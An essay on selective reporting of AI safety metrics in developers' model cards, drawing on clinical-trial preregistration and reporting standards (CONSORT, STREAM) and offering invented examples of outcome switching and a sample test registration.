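# Preventing selective and subgroup reporting of AI safety metrics in model cards

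## Safety metrics in model cards and the terms borrowed from clinical trials

Companies that develop large AI models usually publish test results with each release, in a document called a model card, system card or safety card, depending on the company. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) call all of these documents model reports. Some of the results are safety metrics, which are numbers meant to show how often or how badly a model does something harmful, or how capable it is of helping a person do harm. Companies rely heavily on these numbers when they argue that a model is safe enough to release.

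The company that develops a model also picks the safety tests, runs most of them and writes the model card, so it is free to publish or stress the results that look good. Choosing which results to publish or stress because of what they show is called selective reporting. Clinical medicine has studied this problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it in AI comes from that field.

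### Who writes model reports and who reads them

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages, much shorter than today's cards, to accompany any trained model and cover its intended uses, test data, chosen metrics and results. Much of its purpose was to have results reported by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups, because researchers had found commercial face recognition systems that made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A subgroup figure is the result for one part of a test, such as one user group, language or harm category, while an aggregate figure pools all the parts into one number.

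Current model reports are far longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside testers also contribute, sometimes on terms that let the developer edit their text. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a summary of its tests of the later Claude Mythos 5.2 for that model's system card. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final wording.

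Mitchell and colleagues had a wide readership in mind: software developers choosing a model, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people whom a model's errors might hurt. McCaslin and colleagues stress governments and outside researchers, who need the evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Few of these readers can check a figure themselves. Even with a very detailed report, they may be unable to repeat a test because the model version or the test items may be private.

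### From test items to a printed figure

The Fable 5.1 model card reports a harmless response rate of 94.67%, which is the share of harmful prompts for which the model's response did not facilitate the requested harm. Anthropic staff had to make a choice at each step in producing this figure.

The test prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and each is a single message that gets a single reply. Easier prompts would have raised the rate. Developers differ a good deal in the prompts they choose. OpenAI built the main set of harmful-request tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Comparing OpenAI's rates with Anthropic's would therefore tell a reader very little.

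The next choice was the model configuration, meaning which snapshot of the model to test and with which instructions and safeguards. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 once through the API, the interface for programmers, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation), and once on claude.ai, the consumer site, with a near-final version of its system prompt. Both runs omitted further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. The model scored 94.67% on the API and 99.53% on claude.ai, so its failure rate was about eleven times as high on the API (5.33% against 0.47%). On the API, Fable 5.1 scored lowest of the five Claude models that Anthropic compared. On claude.ai, it came second of four, a hundredth of a percentage point behind the leader. Anthropic reported both figures, but a developer that reported only one could have truthfully presented the same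 model as the worst of its recent releases on this test or as level with the best.

Grading determines which responses count as harmful. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. In one case the model declined to name a requested injection dose but gave specific details on making an injection safer. The graders flagged many responses of this kind for their procedural detail, even when the model discouraged drug use. A more lenient rule would have raised the rate of responses graded harmless without any change in the model.

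Pooling 16 areas and seven languages into one rate requires a weight for each, and if the developer just counts prompts, the areas with the most prompts dominate. On the API, Fable 5.1 fell almost two percentage points below the previous release, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traces most of that gap to the area of illegal substances, which readers could not work out from the aggregate figure. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose that every score carry a path of five levels: the family of related benchmarks, any composite index, the single benchmark, the split within it, and the scoring rule. They also audited more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result.

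The developer must still choose where to print the number and what to print beside it. A model that refused every request would score 100% for harmlessness, so Anthropic also gives the rate at which Fable 5.1 refused benign requests (0% on the API). In the executive summary, Anthropic acknowledges that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The same data would have supported a summary that led with the results from claude.ai.

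### How a trial fixes, registers and reports its primary outcome

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance to, for example, a new drug or a placebo, and then compare the groups. An outcome is anything they measure in the patients for that comparison, and they may measure dozens. If they can decide afterwards which outcome mattered, they will usually be able to report a significant result, even for a drug that does nothing. When such a drug is tested on twenty independent outcomes at the conventional 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

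Clinical trial investigators name a primary outcome before the trial starts. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, describes this as the outcome of main interest and the basis for calculating how many patients the trial needs. The other outcomes are secondary or exploratory. The AI counterpart is a primary metric, which a developer names in advance as the basis for its main conclusion. OpenAI calls the safe completion rate in its Astra card "the primary metric", but the phrase has its trial meaning only if OpenAI chose the metric before it had the results.

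The investigators then enter the outcome in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Since 2005, an influential group of medical journals has required registration before the first patient enrols as a condition of publication (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*). *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* describes the ClinicalTrials.gov rules, which do not accept a broad heading such as "safety" or "depression" as an outcome. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, list four things that specify an outcome: the variable (systolic blood pressure), the analysis metric (change from baseline), the method of aggregation (a median, or a proportion of patients) and the time point. CONSORT is a reporting standard, a list of items that every report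 of a given kind must contain. Its items also include the result for every primary and secondary outcome, an explanation of important changes made after the trial began, and a statement of which additional analyses had been planned.

Preregistration means recording metrics, thresholds and analysis in a time-stamped document before anyone knows the results. A disclosed deviation is a departure from that record that the authors name and explain in the final report. Outcome switching, which misleads readers if undisclosed, means reporting different outcomes from those specified in advance, or changing their rank, definition or timing.

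A subgroup analysis examines the result in one part of the sample, such as women or patients over 65. To claim that a drug works better in women than in men, investigators need an interaction test, which compares the effects in the two subgroups with each other rather than comparing each with zero. An exploratory result comes from an unplanned analysis. It may well be true, but the authors should label it as exploratory and test it again on new data.

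### Seven ways to depart from a plan

Mismatches between registered and published primary outcomes are common. Jones and colleagues found a median rate of 31% across 27 studies and sorted the mismatches into five types, adapting a scheme by Chan and colleagues. In *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) number these types I to V and add several subtler kinds, including changes to the definition and the method of aggregation.

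Here is an invented example of the scheme applied to AI. Before testing a new model, a developer records that its primary metric will be the attack success rate on 500 harmful requests. An automated attacker will make ten attempts at each request, and it succeeds on a request if any attempt gets a harmful response. The developer will test the release version of the model. The secondary metric is the refusal rate when the same requests are made in plain words, without the attacker. In the test, the attacker succeeds on 155 of the 500 requests, or 31%.

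| Discrepancy | In a trial report | In the invented model report |
|---|---|---|
| Downgraded (Type I) | The registered primary outcome appears as a secondary one | The 31% appears in an appendix among "additional robustness results" |
| Omitted (Type II) | The registered primary outcome is missing | The report contains no attack success rate |
| Newly introduced (Type III) | An unregistered outcome appears as primary | The headline is a score on a public safety benchmark that the plan never mentioned |
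| Upgraded (Type IV) | A registered secondary outcome appears as primary | The headline is the refusal rate for plain requests, 98% |
| Changed timing (Type V) | The authors report the outcome at a different time point | The figure comes from a snapshot six weeks older than the released version |
| Changed definition | The name stays the same but the criteria differ | "Harmful response" now covers only complete, working instructions, and the rate falls to 12% |
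| Changed aggregation | A different statistic summarises the same data | The developer counts attempts instead of requests: 200 successes in 5,000 attempts, or 4% |

In ordinary usage, attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests that at least one attempt breaks, and both numbers in the last row are correct. The changes in the last two rows are the hardest kind to spot because the label on the figure stays the same. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding, in which the odds ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.94 (1 means no difference between the groups). Composite figures can also hide changes. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* counted a change to one component of a composite outcome as a new primary outcome, and by that rule a safety index with one test swapped out is a new metric.

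Prieto and colleagues insist that a discrepancy does not establish bias, because it matters when the change came, why, whether the authors disclosed it and how it relates to the results. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its earlier test of influence operations with a broader one that counts partial assistance as harmful. This changed the definition, but Anthropic announced the change, and counting partial assistance makes the grading stricter. Classifying a discrepancy also requires an earlier document to compare against. If a developer has published no dated plan, readers can only compare the new model report with the previous one.

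### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

Randomisation tends to balance the groups in a clinical trial, so a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the treatment. A safety test has no randomised patients, and a developer typically sends prompts to a model, counts the harmful responses, and compares the count with an earlier model's or with a threshold. Chance still affects the count, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. It is harder to establish what the prompts represent. Patients in a trial at least have the disease, whereas a set of prompts may resemble everyday use closely or only loosely. OpenAI modelled its difficult cases on real conversations, but only on challenging ones, so the error rate on them does not indicate the rate in ordinary traffic.

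Safety tests are also easy to rerun. Before the Fable 5.1 release, Anthropic revised an automated attack on its cybersecurity safeguards by removing two tasks, adding seven, upgrading a grader and settling on eight runs per model. It then ran the revised test on Fable 5.1 and three older models. A clinical trial team cannot repeat a finished trial on the same patients when it thinks of a better measurement. Easy reruns make it simpler to search for a favourable figure, but they also help anyone with access to the model check it.

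AI models also keep changing. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026. By the end of that month, it had corrected scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration, removed a comparison plot, and added results from updated versions of its alignment tests. OpenAI cautions that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. In September, METR formed its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 from an early snapshot, and they appeared in November. A preregistered plan for an AI model therefore has to specify the version and safeguards it covers.

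Probably the most consequential difference is that for an AI developer, finding no harm is the good result. The sponsor of a drug trial usually hopes for a clear difference between the groups, and a small or careless trial tends to hide a real benefit, which hurts the sponsor. A careless safety test favors the developer, because a weak attacker, few attempts or a half-hearted effort to draw out what the model can do will all lower the measured danger. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers may be unable to tell whether a low score on a dangerous task reflects a weak model or weak testing. The closer parallel in medicine is the reporting of side effects. Prieto and colleagues cite a comparison of the registry records of 110 trials with their published articles, in which the registry had more serious adverse events in 33 of the 38 cases where the counts disagreed. A plan for AI safety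 testing therefore has to fix how hard the testers will try, as well as name a primary metric in advance.

### Four views on what should govern the figures

Some argue that developers should record their metrics, thresholds and analysis before testing and disclose every later change. They model this on clinical trial registries and want readers to be able to tell whether a result was planned or chosen afterward because it was favorable.

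Others want developers to report everything in a standard form, including the configuration, grading rules and subgroup figures. They think the choice of headline metric matters much less once readers can see all the numbers behind it.

A more distrustful position is that independent evaluators should run the safety tests, because a developer that runs its own can influence the results long before it writes anything down. The evaluators would need enough access to test the model properly and the right to publish without the developer's approval.

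Defenders of discretion reply that tests go out of date quickly, that fixed rules would preserve bad metrics, and that publishing some details would help people who want to cause harm. They think developers know their models best, so developers should decide what to report and be accountable for the decision.

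## The case for fixing metrics and thresholds before testing

The case for preregistering safety tests comes mostly from medicine, where researchers have repeatedly compared the plans for finished trials with the published articles. They found that trial teams often changed their main outcomes, and that the changes tended to favor significant results. Someone who read only the article could not have known about the changes. AI developers are just as free to change which metrics they report.

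### Comparing plans with publications

*Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials, which two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995, with the 122 articles that resulted. In 62% of the trials, the investigators had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. In a typical trial, the articles gave too little data on half of the efficacy outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes to include them in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of several trials).

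The odds that investigators reported an efficacy outcome in full were 2.4 times as high if it was statistically significant, and for harm outcomes they were 4.7 times as high. The harm ratio needs care when applied to AI, because trial teams reported harms more fully when the harms were clear, whereas a developer that wants its model to look safe has the opposite incentive. The 65% is more worrying for AI, since it suggests that data on harm easily go missing even when nobody has much to gain from a particular omission.

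Chan and colleagues also asked the investigators whether they had omitted any outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, despite clear evidence that they had. Some may have lied, but others had probably forgotten or stopped thinking of the abandoned measures as outcomes. Asking a developer whether it has reported everything is therefore a poor substitute for a dated plan.

Mathieu and colleagues (2009) made a similar comparison using public registries. Among 147 adequately registered trials from 2008 in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, they found a discrepancy in the primary outcome in 46 (31%). According to the breakdown by Jones and colleagues, the most common problem was reporting an unregistered primary outcome (22 trials), followed by omitting a registered one (15 trials). Prieto and colleagues report that Mathieu and colleagues could determine which result the change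 favoured in only 23 trials, and that in 19 of those it favoured a significant result. If changes were equally likely to favour or disfavour significance, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 800 times.

Other estimates of how often discrepancies favour statistically significant results are lower. Prieto and colleagues describe a study of 180 trials in high-impact journals, in which 54 of 82 assessable discrepancies (66%) favoured significance. Jones and colleagues report a median of 50% across eight studies, and add that for up to half of the trials nobody could tell whether the change favoured significance.

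The individual studies behind their overall median of 31% for discrepancies ranged from 0% to 100%, and Jones and colleagues rated most of them at moderate to high risk of bias. The median rose to 41% in the studies that used only outcomes registered before the trial began. A team that registers late can enter the outcome it is about to publish, which may be why studies that accepted later registrations found fewer discrepancies. Of nine studies that compared industry-funded trials with others, eight found no significant relationship between funding and discrepancies, and one found that the industry trials were more consistent. Outcome switching is therefore not limited to companies.

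*Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined whether switching outcomes could change what readers believe about a treatment. Of the 389 trials it covered, 130 (33%) had changed a primary outcome. Among the 338 trials with usable data, reported effects were 16% larger where the outcome had changed (a ratio of odds ratios of 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.96). The difference remained after adjustment for funding, trial design and risk of bias, but excluding trials with more than two groups of patients nearly eliminated it (a ratio of 0.96). Much of the association seems to come from those trials, perhaps because they offer more comparisons to choose from. Teams that switch outcomes may also run less rigorous trials in general, which would also inflate their results.

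The trial evidence supports preregistration as a way to detect switched outcomes. About a third of registered trials still have a changed primary outcome, so registration does not stop people from switching. But it leaves a record that lets others catch the change if they check, as the COMPare project later did with five leading medical journals.

### Positive results before and after registration

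If registration restrains selective reporting, positive results should become rarer once everyone registers. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) checked this in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later had been registered before publication, and only 2 of them (8%) showed such a benefit.

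Another of Kaplan and Irvin's findings makes registration look like a plausible cause. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if the investigators had been free to make that measure the primary one, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

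Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the fall. Tougher comparisons do not seem to explain it, since the share of trials with a placebo group barely changed (60% before, 64% after). Industry had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. A shortage of good new drugs is possible, but US regulators had already approved all of the treatments. Kaplan and Irvin had less to say against two other explanations. Ordinary cardiac care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. They state that they cannot show causation.

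Another problem is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if the team registered it before publication, but 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. ALLHAT, a group of three of these trials, had funding from 1993 and published its first results in 2000. At least some of the teams must have registered when their trials were well under way, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of registering before any data exist. The 57% may also have been unusually high. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* looked at 120 very large trials and found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of them, or 28%.

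There are similar hints in psychology, where several comparisons cited in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) found that preregistered studies reported smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Preregistration may not explain the difference, because researchers usually choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be more careful anyway. There is much stronger evidence that researchers switch outcomes than that registration makes published results more accurate.

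### Stating in advance what would count as bad news

Preregistration is still rare in model reports. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes a mild form of it. Under one criterion, the developer should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. The criterion rewards disclosure more than preregistration itself, because a developer that honestly answers "no" can still get full credit.

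They illustrate the criterion with a hypothetical developer. Before testing, it tells the UK and US government AI institutes that it will move its model up a risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Another is that hired attackers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. The developer may change its interpretation later, as long as it acknowledges the change.

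*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports met this criterion. OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic had published thresholds for individual benchmarks. But none of the developers said what combination of results would have led it to a higher risk rating, so readers could not tell whether any result would have raised its rating.

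All three reports came out before STREAM, so nobody had yet asked the developers for this information in that form. Reed and colleagues also have some sympathy for developers that weigh the evidence as a whole, since a holistic judgement is hard to write down in advance. They suggest that developers publish an indicative set of worrying results before testing, without promising to follow it. That would be weaker than a trial registration, but readers could see when a developer had changed its mind.

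A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, proposed a broader measure, a registry linked to a journal that would publish null results. The post ends with doubts about the idea because much safety work is private, writing up failures takes time, and if the registry left out hazardous research, newcomers might be able to use the gaps to find it.

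### What a registration would contain

The test settings need to be fixed in advance along with the metric, because they can change the result. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models with different system prompts, anchors, questions and rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than people usually display, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have defended any one version as reasonable and published it alone.

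Her template therefore asks researchers to register the exact model version, the prompts word for word, the sampling settings, the primary outcome and the treatment of refused or malformed responses. It also asks for the history of pilot runs, including how many prompts the researchers tried and on which models. Vaccaro wrote it for behavioural experiments on AI agents. A safety test needs a few more entries, mainly the state of the safeguards, the effort that goes into the attack and the threshold for a reassuring conclusion. Here is an invented registration for a test of a model's safeguards:

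| Item | What the developer registers |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The version it will release, with a checksum that identifies the file. If it replaces that version, it will repeat the whole test and report both results |
| Safeguard state | All production safeguards on for the primary test; input and output filters off for a secondary test |
| Test items | 400 harmful requests, 100 in each of four categories |
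| Attack effort | A named automated attacker, with ten attempts at each request |
| Primary metric | The share of requests for which at least one attempt gets a harmful response, as judged by a named grading model with fixed instructions |
| Threshold | The developer will call the safeguards adequate only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 10% |
| Runs and stopping rule | One full run of each test; nobody sees the totals before it ends |
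| Subgroups | The four categories, all of which will appear in the report |
| Exclusions | Staff will repeat an attempt that fails for technical reasons once. If it fails again, they will count it as a success for the attacker |
| Pilot runs | Two, on an older model, with 50 requests that are not in the test |

Without a stopping rule, a developer could repeat a test and report only the most favorable run. Suppose the attacker's true success rate is exactly 10%. One run has about a 2.5% chance of producing a confidence interval that lies wholly below 10%. If the developer made ten independent runs and kept the best, the chance would be 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%.

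Without the exclusion rule, staff could also lower the rate by dropping awkward responses after seeing them. Under the rule, a broken attempt counts against the developer, which gives its staff a reason to fix the equipment.

A developer cannot publish 400 requests for help with serious crimes, and it may not want outsiders to know exactly how its attacker works, but it can publish a hash of the plan. A hash is a short string that a standard function computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string. The developer posts the hash on a dated public page before testing and later gives the file to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and checks that the two match. If the plan is short, the developer should first add random text so that nobody can guess the contents and use the hash to confirm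 the guess.

A hash proves only that the file existed on that date. The public cannot tell from it whether the plan was any good, and a developer could post hashes of twenty plans and later reveal the most convenient one. A registry could prevent this by allowing one numbered plan for each test of each release. The developer could also deposit the full plan with a trusted third party, such as a government AI institute. McCaslin and colleagues recommend doing this for sensitive details in general and including a statement from the third party in the model report.

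### One registration, from plan to results

Suppose the attacker succeeds on 34 of the 400 requests in the primary test, or 8.5%. The confidence interval runs from 6.1% to 11.6%, which extends above 10%, so the safeguards miss the registered threshold. A developer with no registered rule might well have reported success because 8.5% is below 10%.

Staff then read the 34 successes and find that in nine of them the model had refused but quoted the request, and the grading model had misclassified the quotation as help. If staff correct only these nine grading errors, the rate falls to 25 out of 400, or 6.3%, with an interval from 4.3% to 9.1%, and the safeguards now pass.

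Staff have looked for errors only among the responses that the grader called harmful, where errors count against the developer. The plan has no procedure for a faulty grader, so any repair is a deviation, and a fair repair must also cover the responses that the grader called harmless. The developer rewrites the grading instructions and regrades everything. This removes the nine false alarms but adds four harmful responses that the grader had missed. The new total is 29, and the interval just crosses the threshold.

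| Result | As registered | After regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Primary metric, all safeguards on | 34 of 400, or 8.5% (6.1% to 11.6%) | 29 of 400, or 7.3% (5.1% to 10.2%) |
| Interval wholly below 10%? | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | 14 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Weapons | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Fraud | 11 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Harassment | 4 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Secondary test, filters off | 142 of 400, or 35.5% | 138 of 400, or 34.5% |

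Beside the table, the developer explains what was wrong with the grader. It states that it changed the grader's instructions after seeing the results and applied the new ones to every response in both tests. Readers who doubt the explanation can ignore the right-hand column.

The developer may still release the model under the registration, but it can no longer write that the safeguards met its target. If it thinks the safeguards are better than the result suggests, it can register a new test with more requests, which would narrow the interval, and report both tests.

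### Running the test first and registering afterwards

A developer could get around registration by running the test in private and then registering only the version that worked. This happens in medicine. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* checked 559 published trials against the registries and found that 92 (16%) had registered only after the study was complete. That kind of cheating is fairly easy to spot because a trial has a public start date and hundreds of people know about it, but a safety test may leave no trace outside the developer's servers.

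Vaccaro discusses a related objection from Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. She replies that researchers need the constraint precisely because experiments are so easy to rerun, and notes that registries for meta-analyses have won wide support even though the data are already available. This is a good argument for wanting preregistration, but it does not show that preregistration would work, since a meta-analyst can also look at the data before registering.

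Her solution is to require researchers to disclose their pilot runs and attest that they have not started collecting data. A dishonest developer could lie about both, but the false statement would be on record, and the developer's own logs or a former employee could later disprove it. That risk would probably deter a large company, but it still depends on somebody being able to see the logs.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a design that depends less on honesty. It is for researchers who use language models to label data, who can keep adjusting the prompt until the labels support their hypothesis. Under the proposal, they settle their procedure on current models and register it, together with a rule for which future models will count. They then run the study on the first eligible model that comes out. Because that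 model does not exist yet when they register, they cannot try out the procedure on it beforehand.

To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues built two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written. Almost certainly none were, since the reviews predated public chatbots. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged on which of two days the person had eaten fewer calories. The later day should have been lower about half the time. They tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on 14 existing models. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

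They registered the whole procedure on March 25, 2026, then ran it on six models released later. The first, Grok 4.20, came out six days after registration. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the last model before registration, six failed on Grok 4.20. Across all releases, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model in the review task, and 32 of 44 in the diary task. Even a researcher who always registered the most promising configuration would have failed at least 60% of the time. Genuine effects, which the team added to the diary data artificially, survived the move to a new model about as well as they survived a second measurement on the old one. The median wait for the next eligible release was about ten days.

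These results are encouraging, but the threshold for a hack in the diary task was very low. A model that guessed at random would pick the later day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31% of the time. Roughly 69% of these lucky hits would then fail on a new attempt, which is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed. They chose the low threshold to catch small manipulations, and the failure rate stayed high at most of the other thresholds they tried. Still, the diary task is weak evidence that hacks are specific to one model. It is better evidence for the simpler point that a result picked out of many tends not to replicate when it has to be specified in advance.

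Thomas and colleagues also departed slightly from their own plan by including GPT 5.4, which had come out shortly before registration and was not on the registered list of pilot models. They disclosed this in a footnote.

An AI developer could borrow this design by registering its safety test before the final snapshot exists, but it would get less protection. Unlike Thomas and colleagues, who had no influence over the next model, a developer builds the model it tests. It can try the test on a checkpoint from the week before, which will resemble the final snapshot far more than one company's model resembles another's. When Thomas and colleagues looked at each company's models separately, they could say only that at least half of the hacks failed, and the samples were small. Registration also doesn't stop a developer from training the model on requests similar to those in the test.

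Developers could reduce both risks by giving up control of the test items. A third party would hold a large private pool of requests and draw the 400 at random after the developer had frozen the snapshot. The developer would know the categories, the attacker and the threshold in advance, but could not have rehearsed or trained on the sample. The third party could also inspect the logs for earlier runs on the same snapshot. Thomas and colleagues point to two registries that make it harder for a developer to register many plans and publish only one. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries, and OSF makes every registration public after an embargo.

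Vaccaro suggests another approach that needs no third party. Researchers can register a range of models, prompts and settings, promise to report the results for every one, and decide in advance how to combine those results, for instance by taking the worst case. A developer that registered five attack methods and promised to use the most successful as its headline result would gain little from trying them in private first, unless it left a stronger attack off the list.

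## The case for reporting every result in a standard form

Registration helps only with tests that somebody registered, and few AI safety tests have been registered so far. Supporters of standard reporting think readers can catch a good deal of selective reporting even when the developer never wrote down what it intended to measure. If every model report must contain the same items, anyone with the list can see what is missing. Standard reporting is also less work for developers, who only have to describe tests they have already run.

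### CONSORT on outcomes and harms

Medicine has had a list of this kind, CONSORT, since 1996, and the 2025 version has 30 items. For every primary and secondary outcome, trial authors must give the number of participants they analysed, the number with data available, the result in each group, and the estimated effect with its uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome, they must give the effect in both absolute and relative terms. In one example that Hopewell and colleagues reprint, 38.2% of one group and 31.9% of the other died or still depended on oxygen. That is a relative reduction of 16% and an absolute reduction of 6.3 percentage points, and a team that reports both cannot present only the more impressive figure.

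Authors must also list each component of a composite outcome separately and account for every participant lost between randomisation and analysis. Safety tests also lose data, for example when staff discard prompts, runs crash or the grader cannot classify a response.

Plans often change for good reasons, so CONSORT allows changes as long as authors report them and say when and why they made them. A change is much less suspicious if investigators make it before seeing each group's results. In a trial that Hopewell and colleagues offer as a model, the monitoring board examined the data without knowing who had received which treatment, and saw that deaths were too rare for the trial to give a clear answer. The steering committee then promoted a secondary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart problems, to joint primary outcome alongside deaths. The published report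 explains the change and how it came about.

Most teams are less forthcoming. In addition to the 102 Danish trials described earlier, Hopewell and colleagues cite 48 Canadian-funded trials, 40% of which had changed a primary outcome. None of the 150 trial reports mentioned a change. The researchers caught the changes because they had the protocols. Someone with only the articles and the checklist would have found nothing wrong, because a team that had made no changes would also not have mentioned any. This seriously limits what a standard form can do by itself, although a form could help by making authors state outright that they changed nothing.

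According to *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, the 2001 CONSORT checklist had a single item on harms, and evidence of poor and lopsided reporting led to a separate extension, CONSORT Harms, in 2004. The 2022 revision holds harms to the same rules as benefits. Authors must fully define the harms they planned to measure, including how and when they assessed them, and explain any changes. For harms they did not plan to measure, they must describe how they identified them and any criteria they used to select them, according to the wording reproduced in *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy*. Under the same rule, an AI developer that describes three worrying incidents from its testing would have to explain whether these were the only ones, the worst ones or a sample.

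CONSORT 2025 adopted parts of the extension. One item covers all harms or unintended events in each group, and another covers how the investigators looked for harms. A team that asks every patient about headaches at every visit will find more headaches than a team that waits for complaints. Hopewell and colleagues advise against the word "safety" because "harms" better reflects what investigators count.

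Trial authors often don't fully follow the extension. Only 3 of the 8 trials in the MDMA review had fully defined their planned outcomes for benefits and harms, and *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that 14 of 58 trials of nose surgery had done so. The comparison is a little unfair to the MDMA teams, because 7 of their 8 trials came out before the 2022 revision.

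### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin and colleagues point to CONSORT as a precedent for STREAM. They also cite the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker, Merck, obscured worrying data for five years before the drug left the market. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) for chemical and biological capabilities.

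| Category | Criteria | What the developer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test bears on, the scores that would be worrying, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the answer key, and the human or automated graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards, and the effort to draw out the model's full ability |
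| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth one point. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

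Several criteria directly address selection. The developer must report how many questions it used. If it used only part of a longer test, it must also give the original number and explain how it chose the subset. It must say which model version it tested and whether it released that version. If it tested only an earlier snapshot, it must estimate how much that snapshot differs in capability from the released model. It must also list the active safeguards and describe any attempts to get around them. Finally, it must disclose how much refusals affected the result, because a low score on a dangerous task could just mean that the model refused to answer.

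McCaslin and colleagues expect developers to report both the mean and the maximum in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can do damage even if the average answer is useless. For full credit, the developer must justify its choice of statistics, give a confidence interval or similar measure, and state how many times it ran the test. Readers will interpret a figure differently if they know it comes from one of ten runs rather than the only run.

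Another criterion covers alternative conditions, such as weaker safeguards or extra tools. McCaslin and colleagues include it partly to combat cherry-picking. In their invented example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions. Its score rises to 52.6% with additional scaffolding (software that guides the model through a task), and to 63.7% when it also has more computing resources and the best of five attempts is counted. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless would report only the first figure.

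A developer that tried no alternative conditions has to say so. It must also describe any notable disagreements among staff about what the results mean, or state that there were none. The preregistration criterion works the same way. These required statements are the main protection against selective reporting, because a developer can no longer leave a question open by saying nothing. If it ran the test with weaker safeguards and disliked the result, it has to publish the result, leave a visible gap or lie.

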